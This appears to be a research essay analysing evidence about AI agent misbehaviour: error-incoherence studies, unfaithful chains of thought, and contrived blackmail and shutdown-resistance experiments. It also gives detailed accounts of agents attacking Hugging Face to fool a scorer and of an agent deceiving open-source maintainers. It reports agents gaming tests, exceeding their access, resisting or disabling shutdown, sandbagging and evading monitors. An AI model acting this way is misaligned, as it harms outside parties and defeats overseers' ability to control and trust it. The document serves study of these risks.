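Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results scatter around their average. Suppose the owners want 100 boxes of paperclips a day. An agent that always makes 110 has a squared bias of 100 and no variance. An agent that makes 90 or 110 with equal probability has no bias and a variance of 100. Their average squared errors are equal, but only the first agent consistently aims at the wrong number. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

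The researchers measured the share of error that came from variance in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and multiple-choice questions about AI safety. Variance made up a larger share of a model's error when it reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were more erratic but about as accurate.

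Model size had a mixed effect. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions, while on the hardest ones their error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. The larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, which suggests they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it steadily over many steps. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

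This fits the consistent preferences Mazeika and colleagues found, because their models answered with a single letter and had no long reasoning in which to drift. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Two features of the measure weaken that forecast. Error-incoherence is variance's share of total error, so it can rise while both squared bias and variance fall. If squared bias drops from 50 to 5 and variance from 50 to 20, error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.8. It also measures how much results vary between runs, without measuring how purposeful each run is. In the AISI simulation, a run could be scored 1 if it ends in a completed attack and 0, the right result, if it doesn't. If the attack rate is p, the squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p), so error-incoherence is 1 − p, which is close to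 1 for any rare harmful act. Astra's score is 0.71, which would make its attacks mostly erratic, even though each one required many steps towards a single aim.

Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks whose training objectives they believe were not seriously wrong. They warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, bias from the faulty objective could dominate as models improve. In the earlier example, an agent whose training rewarded skipping the safety check would skip it more consistently as it learned better.

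### How far the chain of thought reveals the cause

Much of the evidence about why agents act as they do comes from their chains of thought. This text can influence the action, since the model reads it before writing a command. But the network also computes things it doesn't write down, and it can reach an answer first and then write reasons for it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note claiming that a professor favoured one answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was present, the hint had very probably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only about 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39 per cent. In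 the remaining cases, someone reading the reasoning would have seen an argument for the answer but not its main cause.

A cause missing from a model's written reasoning matters less when researchers use that reasoning to form hypotheses and then test them. Google DeepMind inferred from Gemini's reasoning that the model was trying to finish its task, predicted that it would comply with shutdown if the two no longer conflicted, and found that it did. A similar test of Anthropic's blackmail result would remove the reason a model gave for the blackmail and check whether the blackmail stopped. In the runs where the replacement shared the agent's goal, it didn't always stop.

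Developers also rely on chains of thought to catch misbehaviour, and this may be getting harder. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, it said the model was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform undetected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain acts of sabotage.

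OpenAI stressed that these findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade the monitors. It had seen no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, and inferred that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The inference is plausible, because a model that can't work out a long plan internally has to write it somewhere. But it assumes that the monitors can recognise hidden reasoning, and they would miss reasoning that was hidden well. Astra's better record in OpenAI's coding simulation is uncertain for the same reason. If the monitors there read chains of thought, Astra may have been flagged less often partly because its written reasoning revealed less. OpenAI concluded that developers need auditing methods that don't depend on the chain of thought.

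### The charge that the scenarios are contrived

Critics say that experiments like the blackmail study reveal little about real use. The researchers place a secret and a threat in the same few emails, remove most harmless options, and give the agent a goal it must achieve. A model trained on fiction may simply recognise the plot. Fortune (2026) reported that in tests by a Google DeepMind team, the risk that a model would scheme or sabotage to preserve itself dropped to almost nothing when the prompt did not emphasise the goal. It also reported that such emphasis almost never appeared in the prompts businesses use.

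Models also often suspect that they are being tested. In DeepMind's shutdown experiment, Gemini considered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33 per cent of the non-compliant runs, and in 89 per cent when it had been warned in advance. Some of what looks like resistance may therefore be an attempt to solve a puzzle. Suspicion may also make a model behave better. In a version of the blackmail study that had Claude Opus 4 consider whether the situation was real, the model blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. This is only a correlation, since whatever led the model to one conclusion may also have affected its choice. AISI considers awareness of the simulation the main limitation of its Astra results.

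One reply is that some harmful behaviour appears even when prompts don't emphasise goals. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested whether models would protect other models from shutdown. Dawn Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune that their prompts said nothing about the importance of completing tasks. In 99.7 per cent of trials, Gemini 3 Flash nevertheless disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model it had worked well with. The situation was still invented, so the result is a better answer to the objection about prompt wording than to the objection that such scenarios are staged.

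Results from routine tests address the second complaint more directly, because nobody designs these tests to tempt a model into misbehaving. AISI regularly measures hacking skill by having models find hidden strings in simulated systems, under clear rules. The Decoder reports that all five leading models in one review broke the rules, at rates ranging from 7.8 per cent of runs (Claude Mythos Preview) to 14.1 per cent (GPT-5.4). Most of this was cheating on a test, which is far less serious than blackmail. In another routine evaluation, AISI found that agents in 10 of 122 runs had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. OpenAI notes, however, that the agents' instructions hadn't explained how they could use the open internet.

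How much the artificiality matters depends on which number somebody wants to know:

P(harm) = P(situation arises) × P(harmful choice | situation)

The blackmail study estimates only how often agents make the harmful choice once they are in a situation like the one tested. If a comparable situation arose in one of every million tasks and agents made the harmful choice 96 per cent of the time, a billion tasks would produce about 960 cases. If such situations never arose, there would be none. Researchers can estimate how often they arise from a company's records of what its agents did in ordinary work, but not from a contrived experiment.

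## What the records of real incidents show

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment it believed was isolated, and nobody had asked them to attack another company. The agents downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of Hugging Face's servers. The harm was to data and computer systems, far less than the destruction described in the paperclip argument. But the agents were pursuing an ordinary goal, and they wrote down much of their reasoning.

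OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, each published an account of that reasoning on 26 August. OpenAI's is a technical report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on six days that two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent at OpenAI, analysing about 1,300 transcripts.

### From a test question to an intrusion

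The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in, and the instructions forbid any other method. Some of the flaws can't be used in this way, and the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

Most of the agents that began looking for a way to cheat had an impossible task. As METR reconstructs it, their reasoning over the next three days went roughly like this:

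1. One agent concluded that its flaw could never reveal the flag. It noticed that other agents were using the same internal software store, and left a message there asking for help. The store became a message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.
2. Within hours, agents on the board had found a way to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into the program.
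3. From the paper that describes ExploitGym, they inferred that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way.
4. They therefore had to fool the scorer, and to do that they wanted to know how it worked.
5. Hugging Face might hold records of other attempts at such tests, which could contain clues. An agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet, and others used them to get further in.

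Access to Hugging Face was an instrumental goal for the agents, but they were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI hadn't set up any check of the transcripts, and METR believes the agents could have gotten a perfect score by submitting the calculated flag. In Karnofsky's program, their mistake would be an error in `predict`. With a more accurate world model, the agents might still have cheated, but they would have had no reason to attack another company. Someone who knew their goal and assumed they would choose the best means to it would not have predicted the attack.

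### Who joined and who refused

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. Some of the other 500 had finished their runs before it began. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90 per cent joined, though some may have taken part only briefly. About 95 per cent of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Most or all of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

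Participation rose quickly from about 20 per cent once one agent confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. METR found that agents often joined whatever work was under way without thinking much about whether it would help with their own task. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The 700 agents were partly imitating each other, so their decisions were not independent. An agent that had never seen the board might have behaved quite differently, so we can't use the 90 per cent figure to estimate what one agent would do alone.

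METR describes one agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. Another kept using its stolen credentials but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, because of the ethical risk. When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, a second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first obeyed. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. One of them reasoned that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task.

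The agents refused some actions on ethical grounds but continued the attack. Shard theory would explain this, but agents that chose actions by a single score with a penalty for harm could also behave this way, if the penalty were large enough to rule out sending an email but too small to rule out the intrusion.

### What the agents hoped to gain

METR found strong evidence in the transcripts that agents often recognised their behaviour as unintended, and found no case in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The agents understood what OpenAI had permitted, although they were mistaken about the scorer. The transcripts therefore contradict what Fortune (2026) reported in July, that the AI didn't know it was hacking and may not even have considered its work cheating.

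METR also had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
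| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The labelling model classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 of these agents, and solutions or records as the main motive for about 30. METR didn't have time to check the labels in detail. OpenAI's simpler explanation is that the agents tried to cheat by finding the solutions online. METR's explanation seems more likely for agents that already believed their tasks were impossible, since they would not have expected a legitimate solution to exist. But the two motives are hard to tell apart, because records of other attempts could serve both.

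The 66 agents that wanted infrastructure or credentials come closest to matching the prediction that agents will gather resources useful for many purposes. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something interesting. The first agent to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that even the logs of failed attempts might contain new ideas.

One of the main coordinators on the board hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the machines that ran its test. The coordinator seems to have lost interest after other agents found no connection, which is what we would expect if access was only a means to an end. But its transcript stops soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget instead.

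### Weighing one plan against another

The transcripts do include an explicit comparison of plans, though it concerns a smaller choice. An agent was about to submit a flag it had calculated, and considered also tampering with the scoring process. It was more than 90 per cent confident in its method of calculating the flag. It estimated that tampering would help in less than 5 per cent of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20 per cent, and decided against tampering.

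This is close to a calculation of expected utility. If the flag had a 95 per cent chance of being right, submitting it without tampering would succeed 95 per cent of the time. If tampering had a 20 per cent chance of ruining the attempt, the agent could succeed at most 80 per cent of the time. The reasoning METR quotes about joining the attack is much less detailed. An agent usually notes an opportunity and what it hopes might come of it, and sometimes raises an ethical doubt.

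Other agents talked about utility when they decided to sacrifice themselves. Some experiments on the scorer could make an agent fail its own task, so coordinators recruited agents that had little budget left or believed they were already disqualified. One volunteer that still had a very large budget wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent was allowed to run an experiment only if it accepted "permadeath", and it ran the experiment.

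An agent that expects to fail gives up little by volunteering, but it also gains nothing if its only goal is its own score. These agents gave some weight to the success of others. They also showed little attachment to their own continued existence, as Bostrom thought might happen with software that can copy itself. Their vocabulary is weak evidence of how they chose, since a language model is trained on plenty of decision theory and can write "rational" without having calculated anything.

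### Habits that training reinforced

OpenAI explains the attack by how the agents were trained, without attributing a long-term goal to them. Some training tasks were accidentally impossible to solve as intended, and some agents earned rewards by getting around the obstacle. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a way to access the original, copied it exactly and received a positive reward, which reinforced the behaviour.

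When OpenAI later reviewed chains of thought from the training runs that contributed to the research model, it found that this kind of cheating had become more common. In one of these runs, agents also probed their surroundings more and more often. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level overall, but the more serious cases rose sharply. As early as May, an agent in training had left a note in the software store asking other agents for a missing file.

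On this account, an agent needs little more than a tendency to try whatever is available when its task is blocked, and to ask other agents for help. Over several days and with hundreds of helpers, that tendency can produce a long, elaborate plan that no agent had at the start. The quoted reasoning can be explained without an aim that extends beyond the test.

OpenAI supports this account with figures on when agents used the board. Tasks that no model had solved made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to take part. But a maximiser whose goal was to pass would show the same pattern, because it would cheat when it couldn't solve a task honestly and would find more ways to cheat the longer it searched. Time could also explain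 part of the difference, since an agent that solves its task finishes early and has fewer chances to discover the board.

After the incident, OpenAI built a more informative follow-up experiment, an evaluation that measures how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary results, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the system prompt and surrounding program that OpenAI uses in its products. That prompt encourages agents to stay within bounds. A system that would do anything to pass should respond less to such encouragement, unless it also expects to be caught. Clearer instructions had a similar effect in Google DeepMind's shutdown experiment. But OpenAI had withdrawn the research model even from its own researchers after the attack, so OpenAI's new result may come from a different model.

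### Agents on the open internet

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) incident offers a partial comparison. Agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the test covered seven models, and the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs together.

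In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. AISI concludes that the agent did all this to complete its task, and that nobody had instructed it to deceive.

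In some of these runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, as many of OpenAI's agents had correctly concluded about their own tasks. But in other runs the agent had all the instructions it needed and still went beyond the scope of the test. An impossible task therefore isn't necessary for such behaviour, though it may make it more likely.

It is more plausible here than in the OpenAI incident that the agent misunderstood what it was allowed to do. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and hadn't explicitly told them what they were prohibited from doing with it. The agent may also have been mistaken about what was real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes its reasoning that GitHub, the site where the project's programmers share their code, was probably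 "genuinely real". Yet the agent seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the test. If so, it may have had some reluctance to deceive people but not applied it to the developers, because it thought they were fictional. AISI calls the evidence on this point mixed.

As at OpenAI, some agents built on the work of others. One left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. The nine runs with Mythos 5 were therefore not independent, so dividing 9 by 43 would give a misleading estimate of how often the model behaves this way by itself.

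On 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic also disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. All three disclosures therefore come from tests of hacking skill, in which the model is assigned to break into something. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. These incidents show that agents can choose such actions against real targets, but not how often comparable situations arise in ordinary work.

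### Limits of the evidence

The attack on Hugging Face happened once, among agents that influenced one another, so there is no control group. Investigators can't rerun it with the message board removed or the tasks made solvable, because OpenAI has locked away the model that led the attack.

OpenAI also decided much of what outsiders could learn. It set the dates that METR could investigate, agreed on the questions with METR in advance, and could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed METR to publish only thirty verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning. METR states that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. But one of the passages OpenAI removed described how it had trained and used the research model, and outsiders would need that information to distinguish a reinforced habit from a goal.

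METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It admits that worries about discouraging companies from inviting investigators influenced some decisions about the text, but it stands by its findings. Its investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR has acknowledged that a full inquiry into this question could take weeks or months. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported that AISI investigated an incident in its own laboratory and declined interviews about it. AISI plans an independent review by METR.

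The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the analysis. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it didn't make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious contribution as routine diagnostics. METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but isn't confident it would have detected any. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified to practise fooling the scorer. All the falsified entries METR found were small, obvious tests.

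Even an accurate transcript may leave out the cause of an action, as the experiments with hints showed. The agents seem to have assumed that the scorer wouldn't look at their chains of thought, so they had little incentive to disguise their reasoning. But if training had reinforced a tendency to join other agents, an agent might have joined the attack for that reason and then written that it hoped to learn about the scorer. One could test this by telling new agents exactly how the scoring works and seeing whether they still join.
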